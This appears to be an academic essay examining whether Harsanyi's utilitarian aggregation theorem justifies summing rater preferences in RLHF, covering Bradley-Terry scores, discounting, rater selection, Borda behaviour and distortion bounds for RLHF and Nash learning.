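Defenders can answer that the owners will use their own beliefs to decide whether to build the system together. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, wants to make sharing attractive enough that countries don't build competing systems in a hurry. That depends on whether each side expects to gain. A planner who wants people to end up better off has no such reason to honour a mistaken belief. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires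 Non-Markovian Rewards*, similarly argues that the bargain is socially suboptimal when the AI system has better information than its owners. On this view, the developer should apply the system's own probabilities to everyone's utilities, which restores Harsanyi's fixed weights.

The result also depends on the owners knowing each other's beliefs and continuing to disagree. Critch points out that if Bob has seen something Ann hasn't, she should treat his belief as evidence, and might even accept a lower weight in return for his information. Owners may also misreport their beliefs to gain influence. Pareto optimality alone doesn't prevent unfairness, since a policy that serves only Ann can be Pareto optimal.

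### Weights that change with time

People with the same beliefs can still differ in how much they care about the future. Reinforcement learning represents this with a discount factor, a number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. With a factor of 0.5, the same reward is worth 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two.

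Pitis shows what can go wrong with an agent that has two objectives, work and play. At each step it can do one of them. Playing earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weights:

| Plan | Total value at the start |
| --- | --- |
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
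| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same weights and again prefers to play first, so it puts off work every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis rules out this behaviour by requiring dynamic consistency, which means that what the agent now prefers to do tomorrow must be what it will prefer when tomorrow comes. He proves that if a rule for combining preferences must cover people with any discount factors and let each person's preferences matter, it cannot satisfy dynamic consistency, the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference together. The result assumes that rewards are Markovian, meaning they depend only on the current situation and action.

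The way out is to let the weights depend on history. Seen from the start, a reward three steps away has already shrunk by the discount factor three times. To keep following the original plan, the agent must therefore multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor at every step. If Ann's factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, equal weights change as follows:

| Steps taken | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Ann's share |
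| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 85% |

The same change stops the agent from procrastinating. After one day of play, the weights are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before starting work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts working. To keep track of the weights, it needs only one extra number per objective, not a record of everything it has done.

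Keeping the agent consistent, however, makes Ann's weight about 357 times Bob's after ten steps. Bob might have accepted this at the start, when he cared little about step ten. At step ten he cares about the present as much as he ever did, but the agent is still following a plan based on his earlier preferences. Pitis accepts that later preferences should count too and proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which moves the weights part of the way back towards their starting values at each step.

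He tests this on a version of the work and play example in which the agent's taste gradually shifts from constant play to playing once every ten steps. With no memory of earlier weights, the agent plays for five steps before switching to the new pattern, and the plan is worth 2.635 by its initial preferences. With full memory, the agent plays once and then works forever, ignoring its new taste, and the plan is worth 3.200 by those initial preferences. If it keeps 90% of the accumulated weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps, for a value of 3.105.

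Fixed weights remain consistent if everyone has the same discount factor, or if raters score a complete answer and training doesn't discount within it. When an agent works for many people over a long period, its developer could impose a single discount factor on everyone, much as a planner might impose a single set of probabilities. Pitis leaves open whether there is an "objective" time preference that would justify this. A shared discount factor is harder to defend than shared probabilities, because evidence can show that Bob was wrong about the colour of a cake but not that he was wrong to want it today.

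## Are raters' rewards the kind of utility the theorem is about?

Harsanyi's theorem is about sums of VNM utilities, which represent how people rank gambles, whereas a reward model's scores come from choices between pairs of answers. A developer who cites the theorem to justify adding the scores therefore has to show that the scores are VNM utilities and that they belong to the people whose interests should count.

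### Appeals to the theorem in AI research

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the theorem as the usual technical argument for having AI systems serve people's combined preferences. Those who rely on the theorem start from different kinds of utility.

The 2013 LessWrong post on coherent extrapolated volition uses the kind of utility Harsanyi meant. It assumes that every person and the AI rank options by expected utility, that the weak Pareto condition holds, and that everyone ranks at least one pair of options the same way. It also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, because people or the AI might otherwise gain by creating, destroying or modifying other people. These premises imply that the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. But they concern an imagined AI that already has those functions,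 and the post offers no method for finding them.

*Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018) derives a variant of the theorem that starts from a group's choices instead of its ranking. If the members share the same beliefs and make a Pareto-optimal choice among options and random mixtures of them, that choice maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, as the cake-dividing robot's policy does. On these grounds, abramdemski calls utilitarian altruism "the most coherent way to care about others", but thinks the theorem is mainly about how groups can govern themselves coherently.

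A commenter objected that the weights may only describe the choice after the fact, and abramdemski largely agreed. Suppose Ann and Bob, as a group, maximise the product of their utilities, a rule that Harsanyi's theorem excludes. If they can split a total utility of 1 in any proportion, each gets 0.5, which fits equal weights. If each unit of utility Bob gives up instead gives Ann 2, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 0.5, which fits a weight for Bob twice as large as Ann's, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

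More recent papers apply the theorem to utilities estimated from comparisons. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose a way to learn which of two answers has the higher average utility across users. They cite Harsanyi to explain why the average matters, listing his 1955 premises and adding the premise that society treats users symmetrically. They concede in a footnote that their utilities are for outcomes that are certain, whereas the theorem's are for lotteries.

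In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study how a developer could combine separately estimated preferences. They cite the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums, and note that it requires the expected utility axioms over a convex set of prospects, one that contains every mixture of its members. But they estimate the utilities they add by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between two options.

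### What a Bradley-Terry score measures

Suppose Ann picks answer X over answer Y 95% of the time, and Bob picks Y over X 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Ann's scores differ by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, in favour of X, and Bob's differ by ln(0.73/0.27), or 1.0, in favour of Y. The summed scores favour X, but Bob may care more about the choice than Ann does and answer less consistently because he pays less attention.

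Aouad and colleagues use a standard derivation of the formula that makes the ambiguity easy to see. Each time Bob compares two answers, he values each one at its utility to him plus a random error, and picks the one with the higher total. The formula follows if the errors have a particular distribution with the same spread for everyone. Suppose Bob's errors are instead five times as large as Ann's. A difference of 5 in his utilities then produces the same choice probabilities as a difference of 1 in hers, and the model estimates both differences as 1.

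Bob might even have no doubts. If he reads only 46% of the comparisons, always picks Y in those, and clicks at random on the rest, he will still pick Y in 46% + 27% = 73% of cases. Conversely, a rater who picks X every time may care very little, but no finite gap fits those choices perfectly because the formula never reaches 100%.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common version of the formula that multiplies utility by a "rationality parameter". When the parameter is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, they choose the better option more reliably. Choices between outcomes that are certain reveal only the product of the parameter and the utility. We can separate the two only by assuming something about one of them, and reward models usually assume that everyone has the same parameter.

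Consistency of choice and strength of feeling are different but easily confused. Aouad and colleagues equate users who almost always choose the same way with those who "care most strongly (or have the most informed opinion)". But a proofreader can be certain which of two sentences has the misplaced comma without caring much about it, and a patient may waver between two treatments because so much depends on the decision.

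If Bob's errors are five times as large as Ann's for every answer, his scores are all one fifth of what they would otherwise be, which only changes their unit. If his underlying utilities were VNM utilities, his scores are too, and adding them to Ann's gives a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi described, with a weight of 1 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob. The theorem's conclusion still holds, but the weights now depend on the size of each rater's errors, so a rater has less influence over the model just because they are tired or reading in a second language.

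Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted each participant's preferences separately in four datasets of human choices. In the datasets on allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, participants' fitted preferences differed mostly in magnitude rather than direction. An unweighted sum gives more influence to participants with larger magnitudes, and a participant can have a large magnitude just by answering consistently.

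Errors that vary from one comparison to another can't be corrected by a change of unit, because they stop the scores from being a linear function of the raters' utilities. For example, raters may notice a clumsy sentence but overlook a false claim about a drug. Their scores will then show a large gap for style and a small one for accuracy, even if accuracy matters far more to them.

### Why gambles matter to a chatbot

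Gambles matter here even though each user receives a definite answer, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt in different ways. A trained model is therefore a prospect, and RLHF evaluates it by the average score of the answers it might give. This is the right calculation for VNM utilities, but it may be the wrong one for scores based on consistency.

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. A poor answer overlooks a dangerous interaction, a fair answer explains it in clumsy prose, and a good answer explains it well. Raters pick the fair answer over the poor one only 73% of the time, because the danger is easy to miss, and pick the good answer over the fair one 88% of the time. But if they knew what each answer contained, they would all prefer the fair answer for sure to any gamble between the good and poor answers with less than a 90% chance of the good one.

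| | Bradley-Terry score | VNM utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor answer | 0 | 0 |
| Fair answer | 1 | 0.9 |
| Good answer | 3 | 1 |
| Chatbot that always gives the fair answer | 1 | 0.9 |
| Chatbot that gives the good or the poor answer with equal chances | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Every rater would prefer the steady chatbot, but a developer who maximises the sum of scores will choose the erratic one. This choice violates the Pareto principle, a premise of the theorem that was supposed to justify summing the scores.

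The footnote by Aouad and colleagues therefore raises a substantive issue. In their appendix, they evaluate a trained model by users' expected utility over its possible answers, and Wojtowicz and colleagues average each person's utility over a model's random choices. Both calculations assume that people would rank these random choices by their average Bradley-Terry scores.

A developer could test this by asking raters about gambles. If the poor, fair and good answers score 0, 1 and 3, a rater should be indifferent between getting the fair answer for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the good answer and a two-in-three chance of the poor one. The scores are linear in VNM utility if raters' indifference points match them across many sets of answers, but not if raters consistently demand, say, a 90% chance of the good answer. The developer could also include gambles among the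 comparisons from the start and fit a formula in which the probability of a choice depends on its expected utility, as in the version Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present. If that formula fitted the data well, the utilities in it would be VNM utilities.

Neither test compares Ann's unit with Bob's. To do that, the developer needs a common unit and evidence about attention. If paying Bob to concentrate raised his gap from 1 to 5 while his answers about gambles stayed the same, inattention would have caused his original small gap. The developer also needs to check the assumed distribution of errors, because the same percentages would make Ann's gap 2.7 times Bob's, instead of 3.0 times, if the errors were normally distributed.

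The experiment in *The Sign Estimator* is a fair test of whether a training method can recover average utilities, but it doesn't show whether those utilities reflect how people rank gambles or how much they care. Aouad and colleagues took 200 simulated people, each based on a long interview with a real person, and asked a language model for the probability that each would prefer one answer to another. They converted the probabilities into utilities and treated the average of these as the truth that a method should recover.

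### Which preferences belong in the sum

Even with a perfect measure of preferences, we would still have to decide which preferences to measure. Harsanyi distinguished people's personal preferences, which reflect their own interests, tastes and attachments, from their ethical preferences, which they would have if they set their own position aside and judged impartially. The utilities in the sum represent personal preferences. Ethical preferences rank options on society's behalf, so they correspond to social utility, on the other side of the equation.

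Raters often supply ethical judgements. When a developer asks Ann which of two answers about immigration is fairer, she isn't reporting how much either answer would benefit her. Adding such judgements together can still yield a weighted sum of personal utilities. Suppose Ann, judging impartially, would give two groups of users weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and Bob would give them 0.2 and 0.8. If they agree about each group's utilities, the average of their judgements has weights of 0.4 and 0.6. But these weights come from the raters' moral opinions, and the averaging works only if each rater's impartial ranking is already a weighted sum, which it won't be for a rater who thinks a chatbot must never lie, whatever the consequences.

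Harsanyi, too, wanted to count only some personal preferences. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their choices, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind for rational choice. He thought social utility should depend on true preferences, leaving out any based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others and so can't require anyone to help satisfy a person's ill will.

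Someone who shows a chatbot a business plan with a fatal flaw may choose praise over a warning, but they would want the warning if they knew about the flaw. A developer who trains on that choice is using the person's manifest preference, while Harsanyi's sum requires their true preference. Raters who have time to check the plan may give ratings closer to the true preference, but they are then estimating what somebody else would want.

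The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* that the reasoning that led Harsanyi from actual to informed preferences should have led him on to happiness. Álvaro de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, rejects Harsanyi's reliance on preferences more completely and looks for a standard of how well off people are that doesn't depend on their subjective attitudes.

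John Broome also moves away from preferences but keeps the theorem. Like Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he reads it as a result about what is good for each person. A person's mistaken beliefs then cause less trouble, because an unsafe drug can be bad for Ann even if she is certain it is harmless. This reading requires a defensible account of what is good for people that satisfies the expected utility axioms. Raters' choices are then one source of evidence about the quantities being summed, rather than part of the sum.

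### Counting the same interest twice

Preferences cause another difficulty when people care about one another. Let $v_A$, $v_B$ and $v_D$ measure how well things go for Ann, Bob and their neighbour Dan. Bob and Dan each care only about themselves, so their utilities are $v_B$ and $v_D$. Ann cares about Bob as much as herself, so hers is $v_A + v_B$. The unweighted sum is

$$(v_A + v_B) + v_B + v_D = v_A + 2v_B + v_D$$

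Bob's interests count twice because he has a friend and Dan doesn't. This can change a decision:

| Option | Bob's gain | Dan's gain | Sum of interests | Sum of utilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help Bob | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Help Dan | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Choosing different weights can't restore equal treatment for all three. With weights $a_A$, $a_B$ and $a_D$, society multiplies Ann's interests by $a_A$ and Bob's by $a_A + a_B$. If their interests can vary independently, strong Pareto requires every weight to be positive, so Bob's interests always count for more than Ann's. This is because Ann wouldn't mind losing one unit so that Bob could gain one. Bob would be better off and nobody else would object, so strong Pareto requires society to approve.

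The effect is larger when people care about each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention recursive utility functions, in which one person's utility depends on another's. Suppose Ann's utility is $v_A$ plus half of Bob's utility, and Bob's is $v_B$ plus half of Ann's. Then Ann's utility is $\tfrac{4}{3}v_A + \tfrac{2}{3}v_B$ and Bob's is $\tfrac{2}{3}v_A + \tfrac{4}{3}v_B$. Their utilities add up to $2v_A + 2v_B$, so each of them counts for twice as much as Dan.

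Hostility has the opposite effect, which helps to explain why Harsanyi excluded it. Suppose Ann and Bob are enemies, with utilities of $v_A - 2v_B$ and $v_B - 2v_A$. If something lowers both $v_A$ and $v_B$ by 1, each loses 1 but gains 2 from the other's loss. Both therefore prefer it, so the Pareto principle requires society to harm them both. If we remove the malice and count only $v_A$ and $v_B$, society no longer has any reason to harm them, but it overrides what they both want.

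Ng objects that using informed preferences counts some people's interests more than once, but he limits the objection to what he calls pure concern for others. If Ann is happier when Bob does well, that happiness is part of her own life and belongs in $v_A$. The sum counts Bob's interests again only if it also includes the further concern she would have for him even if his success never affected her feelings. A developer can't use raters' choices to separate these two motives, and would have to ask about them directly.

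Rating instructions can produce similar overlaps. If a developer tells raters to judge which answer would help the user most, all the ratings of an answer represent the same user's interests. Adding up the ratings then counts a user five times if five raters judged the answer and three times if three did, as can happen in HelpSteer2. Averaging the ratings for each prompt removes this distortion.

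### Raters and the people affected

The theorem applies to a given list of people, so someone has to decide who is on it. For a chatbot that serves the public, the list might include its users, the people they ask about and anyone else affected by the results. The raters are usually a much smaller group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training on the pooled judgements of an unrepresentative group of contractors "optimizes an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

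Suppose a user asks for a funny review of a local restaurant, and one answer invents a story about rats in the kitchen. Every rater finds it funnier and picks it. If the raters are the whole society, the Pareto principle requires the model to favour that answer. But if the society also includes the restaurant's owner, the principle doesn't apply, and the owner's loss might outweigh the amusement. Leaving the owner out gives them a weight of zero. Similarly, Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a developer who pools comparisons anonymously has already fixed people's weights in training by choosing who provides the labels.

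Wojtowicz and colleagues' kidney data show that raters and affected people can be different groups. The utilities represent participants' views about which patient should receive a kidney, and each participant's welfare is measured by how well a model's decisions match those views, compared with choosing at random. A participant therefore loses welfare when a model goes against their opinion, but the sum doesn't include the welfare of the patient who goes without a kidney. The method could equally well use patients' utilities, but the participants' answers express ethical preferences about how to treat other people.

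The question remains when written principles replace raters. Some developers train models to follow a "constitution", a list of rules about how the model should behave. Halpern and colleagues observe that such a list results from combining people's preferences about principles, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

### Ratings as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise AI developers for treating all these inputs as the same thing. They separate welfare preferences, which concern a person's own life, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social concerns, and from elicited preferences, which are whatever a training method collects. They think Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to welfare preferences. Most ratings of language models are narrower judgements, such as how well an answer follows instructions. An answer can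 follow instructions perfectly without being good for the user or anyone else. A model of such judgements may also be a poor guide outside the setting in which raters made them.

In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the replies makes sense as a way to measure users' immediate enjoyment, but less sense as a way to decide whether the chatbot should write the stories, because it leaves out the copyright holders' legal and moral claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto instead.

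Their other main example concerns harm. If most raters fail to notice when an image or phrase demeans some group, a model trained on the majority's ratings will probably produce such material. A developer might do better to recruit raters from that group, or even to give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. Both approaches depart from an equal sum of ratings, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that they may serve people better even if Harsanyi's sum is the right ideal.

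Someone who wants to maximise the sum of people's utilities can accept all of this, because the sum can be the goal even if ratings are only evidence about it. Similarly, a doctor can aim at a patient's health without treating each blood test as a component of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves make this distinction when they warn against confusing a rule for combining ratings with the social objective the rule is meant to serve.

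Suppose ten raters judge whether a joke demeans deaf people. The two deaf raters say it does, and the eight hearing raters say it doesn't. Before seeing any ratings, the developer thinks both answers are equally likely. Past cases suggest that deaf raters judge such jokes correctly 90% of the time and hearing raters 55% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The deaf raters' verdicts multiply the odds that the joke is demeaning by 9 × 9 = 81. The hearing raters' verdicts divide the odds by (0.55/0.45)⁸, or about 5. The probability that the joke is demeaning is therefore about 94%, even though eight of the ten raters said it wasn't. The developer can then estimate how the joke would affect each person who might hear it, and add up those effects.

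Harsanyi's theorem supports only the final step. The weights on the ratings come from the raters' reliability, while the weights on people's utilities reflect how much each person's interests should count. A hearing user's enjoyment of the joke still counts in full, even though a hearing rater's opinion has little influence on the estimate. On this reply, the developer has a good deal of extra work to do, because a reward model fitted directly to pooled comparisons contains no estimate of anyone's reliability and no account of how a rating relates to the lives of the people an answer affects.

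Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the sum as a goal, so better evidence wouldn't satisfy them. They accept that people can make some interpersonal comparisons. For example, they think one person's risk of severe illness should obviously count for more than another's slight inconvenience in wearing a mask. But they hold that each such comparison needs a moral justification, and that utility theory can't provide one. They also think that no computer could feasibly optimise humanity's combined preferences, and that no AI developer has an incentive to try.

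Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected should instead negotiate standards for each kind of system, so that chatbots avoid harmful language and self-driving cars follow the rules of the road. People who disagree about how to rank every outcome may still agree on rules like these. A utilitarian could also support the proposal if negotiated rules led to better results than direct attempts to maximise the sum. They allow for this argument, but they value negotiation because it doesn't require everyone to accept a single scale for measuring results.

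## Does training on pooled comparisons maximise the sum of utilities?

Suppose people's utilities are on a common scale, and everyone compares answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula with errors of the same size. Standard RLHF fits one set of scores to all their comparisons. If those scores matched people's average utilities, training would maximise the sum of utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, with equal weights.

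An example from Aouad and colleagues shows that the two can differ even in sign. A chatbot can keep its current answer or switch to a new one. Switching raises utility by 1 for 70% of users and lowers it by 3 for the other 30%, so the average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, users in the larger group pick the new answer 73.1% of the time and users in the smaller group pick it 4.7% of the time. Overall, it wins

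$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.047 = 0.526$$

of its comparisons. The score gap that predicts 52.6% is ln(0.526/0.474), or about 0.10, so the fitted reward favours a switch that lowers average utility.

This happens because the formula compresses large differences. A gain of 1 raises a user's chance of picking the new answer by 23 percentage points, from 50% to 73%. A loss of 3 lowers it by 45 points, only about twice as much. If the smaller group lost 100 instead of 3, the average change would be −29.3, but the new answer would still win 51.2% of comparisons and the fitted reward would still favour it.

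### Why fitted scores follow the Borda count

With more than two answers, the fitted scores rank them by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn alternatives. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. Let $P(y, z)$ be the share of people who pick $y$ over $z$, and let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ be the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting means choosing scores $r$ to minimise

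$$-\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\left[P(y,z)\,\ln \sigma(r_y - r_z)\right]$$

where $y$ and $z$ are random draws from the pool of answers.

1. At the best fit, a tiny change in $r_y$ makes no difference to this quantity. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(r_y - r_z)] = \mathbb{E}_z[P(y,z)]$. The share of wins that the scores predict for $y$ therefore equals its actual share.
2. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$.
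3. The left-hand side is $f(r_y)$, where $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t - r_z)]$. This function is the same for every answer and always increases with $t$, so the answer with the higher Borda score also has the higher fitted score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 1 back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it to rate players in tournaments.

To see what this rule rewards, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer.

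| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda score | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1.5 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

B comes first because nobody ranks it last, even though a majority prefers A. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. If developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, A wins instead, because a majority prefers it to both other options.

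The comparisons don't determine which answer has the higher average utility. B probably does if the 60% find it nearly as good as A, but A does if the 60% find B nearly as bad as C and the 40% care little about any of the three.

The result also depends on how often each answer appears in the pool. If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win, B outranks A only when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. A language model that often writes paraphrases of C would therefore help B, just as adding a very bad answer could change the winner under relative utilitarianism. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though someone still has to decide when two answers count as near-duplicates.

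### Firm preferences count for less

Aouad and colleagues also work out how much weight pooled training gives each person. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features and assume that person $i$'s utility is the dot product of those features with $\theta_i$, a list of how much that person cares about each feature. The target is the average of the $\theta_i$. Let $X$ be the difference in features between the two answers in a comparison, and let $b$ be the list that training fits.

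1. As in the Borda proof, the best fit matches predicted choices to actual ones, now weighted by the features: $\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma(X \cdot b)X] = \mathbb{E}_i\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma(X \cdot \theta_i)X]$.
2. Suppose $X$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A standard result, Stein's lemma, then says that $\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma(X \cdot \theta)X] = \Sigma\theta\,\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma'(X \cdot \theta)]$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$.
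3. Applying this to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ shows that $b$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}_i[w_i\theta_i]$, with $w_i = \mathbb{E}_X[\sigma'(X \cdot \theta_i)]$.

The slope $\sigma'$ equals $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$, which is the variance of a choice between two options. It is 0.25 for someone who picks each answer half the time, 0.09 for someone who picks one of them 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%. People whose choices are more predictable therefore get smaller weights.

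One of the paper's examples has two equally common types of user and two features. We can call the users Ann and Bob, and the features detail and formality. Ann gains 2 for each unit of detail and loses 1 for each unit of formality, while Bob gains 1 for each unit of formality and doesn't care about detail. On average, a unit of detail is worth 1 and formality is worth nothing. If the feature differences are independent with variance 1, Ann's weight is 0.14 and Bob's is 0.21. Ann's is lower because she has stronger preferences and chooses more predictably. The fitted reward is therefore proportional to 0.28 for detail and 0.07 for formality, so training pushes the chatbot towards formality that people on average don't want.

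In Aouad and colleagues' formula, a person's weight shrinks in proportion as their utilities grow, so weight times utility levels off instead of falling to zero. This is milder than their conclusion that training ignores people whose preferences are extremely strong. With these features, a very strong preference affects the fitted reward about twice as much as Bob's does, however strong it becomes. Training therefore gives people with very firm preferences nearly equal influence, much as if the developer had rescaled their utilities to a common range.

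With normally distributed differences, the fitted reward is still a weighted sum of people's utilities with positive weights, so it has the form that Harsanyi's theorem requires. But the weights aren't equal, and nobody chose them. They change whenever someone's preferences change or the developer shows raters pairs of responses that differ more, because this makes the raters' choices more predictable.

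### What one comparison per person leaves out

A better way of fitting the scores wouldn't solve the problem in general. Compare the users in the 70/30 example with a second population, in which everyone gains 0.10 from the new answer:

| | Share who pick the new answer | Average change in utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% gain 1, 30% lose 3 | 52.6% | −0.2 |
| Everyone gains 0.10 | 52.6% | +0.10 |

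If each person makes one comparison, the two populations produce the same data, however many people take part. No method can then determine whether the switch raises or lowers average utility.

Pooled comparisons don't reliably reveal total utility because the Bradley-Terry formula relates utility to choice probability by a curve. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) contrast it with a simpler model in which each person votes for an option with a probability equal to their utility for it. The number of votes is then an unbiased estimate of total utility, even with only one vote per person. Halpern and colleagues note that average utilities can't be recovered reliably if the relation between utility and choice probability isn't a straight line.

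### How much average utility can training lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best achievable average. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x) - u(y)))$. The number $\eta$, which they call the temperature, measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. At $\eta = 1$, someone choosing between an answer with utility 1 and an answer with utility 0 picks the better one 73% of the time, and at $\eta = 5$, 99.3% of the time. In the limit of very large $\eta$, people always pick the answer they prefer, so their choices show how they rank the answers but not how strongly they prefer one to another.

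If each person makes one comparison and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. The proof hides one good answer among many others. With $\eta = 5$, suppose 20% of users give the special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while the remaining 80% give the special answer 0 and the others 0.1. Every answer then wins about half of its comparisons against every other, so a method can only guess which one is special. That answer has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the rest.

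Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit scores, achieves this bound exactly. It looks for a policy (a probability distribution over answers) that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the policy always gives that answer. If majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy gives each of the three some of the time.

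The proof bounds the curve $\sigma(\eta d) - \tfrac12$ with two straight lines. For utility differences $d$ between 0 and 1, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope $\eta/4$, and above the line joining its endpoints, which has slope $\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12$. The ratio of these slopes is the bound above. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility, and replacing the curve with these lines once turns this into a statement about average utilities. The corresponding proof for RLHF makes the replacement twice, so the ratio is squared.

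| $\eta$ | Best possible guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The RLHF column applies when there is no limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues also show that, without this limit, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

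The gap can become far larger when training has to stay close to the starting model, as it does in practice. Here is a version of their example with $\eta = 10$:

| Answer | Utility for 4,999 users in 5,000 | Utility for 1 user in 5,000 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Suppose F appears in the comparisons 22,000 times as often as D or E. Both lose to F almost every time, but E wins 0.0245% of these contests and D wins 0.0223%, so E gets the higher fitted score. Suppose also that the starting model almost never writes F, and that the limit on how far training can move the model keeps F rare. Between D and E, RLHF then selects E, even though D's average utility is 500 times as high. Nash learning would select D, which wins 73% of its direct comparisons with E.

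This example depends on an extreme mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse how the mismatch affects a version of RLHF that clips rewards. They reach a more favourable verdict, calling RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*.

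Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee for average utility, but it doesn't compute Harsanyi's sum. In the 70/30 example it also chooses the harmful switch, because a majority prefers the new answer. When majority preferences form a cycle, its comparisons between policies violate transitivity, which the theorem assumes of social preferences, so no social utility function can represent them.

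All these bounds describe worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion on people's actual ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per respondent and used held-out ratings to calculate utilities. In the group that fared worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. Their method, which can serve different groups different coffees, reduced this to 1.08. Similarly, if half of a chatbot's users want one answer and half want another, it can satisfy only half of them on average by treating everyone alike, but can satisfy them all if it knows which group each user belongs to.

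### Counting agreements instead of fitting probabilities

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the average by assuming more about how people differ. Their sign estimator selects the reward that agrees with the most rater choices, ignoring how probable the reward makes each choice. The method differs from the usual training procedure only in the quantity it minimises.

The method assumes that people's utilities for an answer are spread symmetrically around the average, so that as many people exceed it by any given amount as fall short of it by that amount. If two answers have the same average utility, deviations in favour of one then cancel deviations in favour of the other, and each is chosen half the time. Raising one answer's average utility makes everyone more likely to choose it, so it is chosen more than half the time. The majority therefore prefers the answer with the higher average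 utility, and a reward fitted to match as many choices as possible will rank the two correctly. Standard RLHF can still go wrong under this assumption, as it does with Ann and Bob, whose preferences lie at equal distances on opposite sides of their average.

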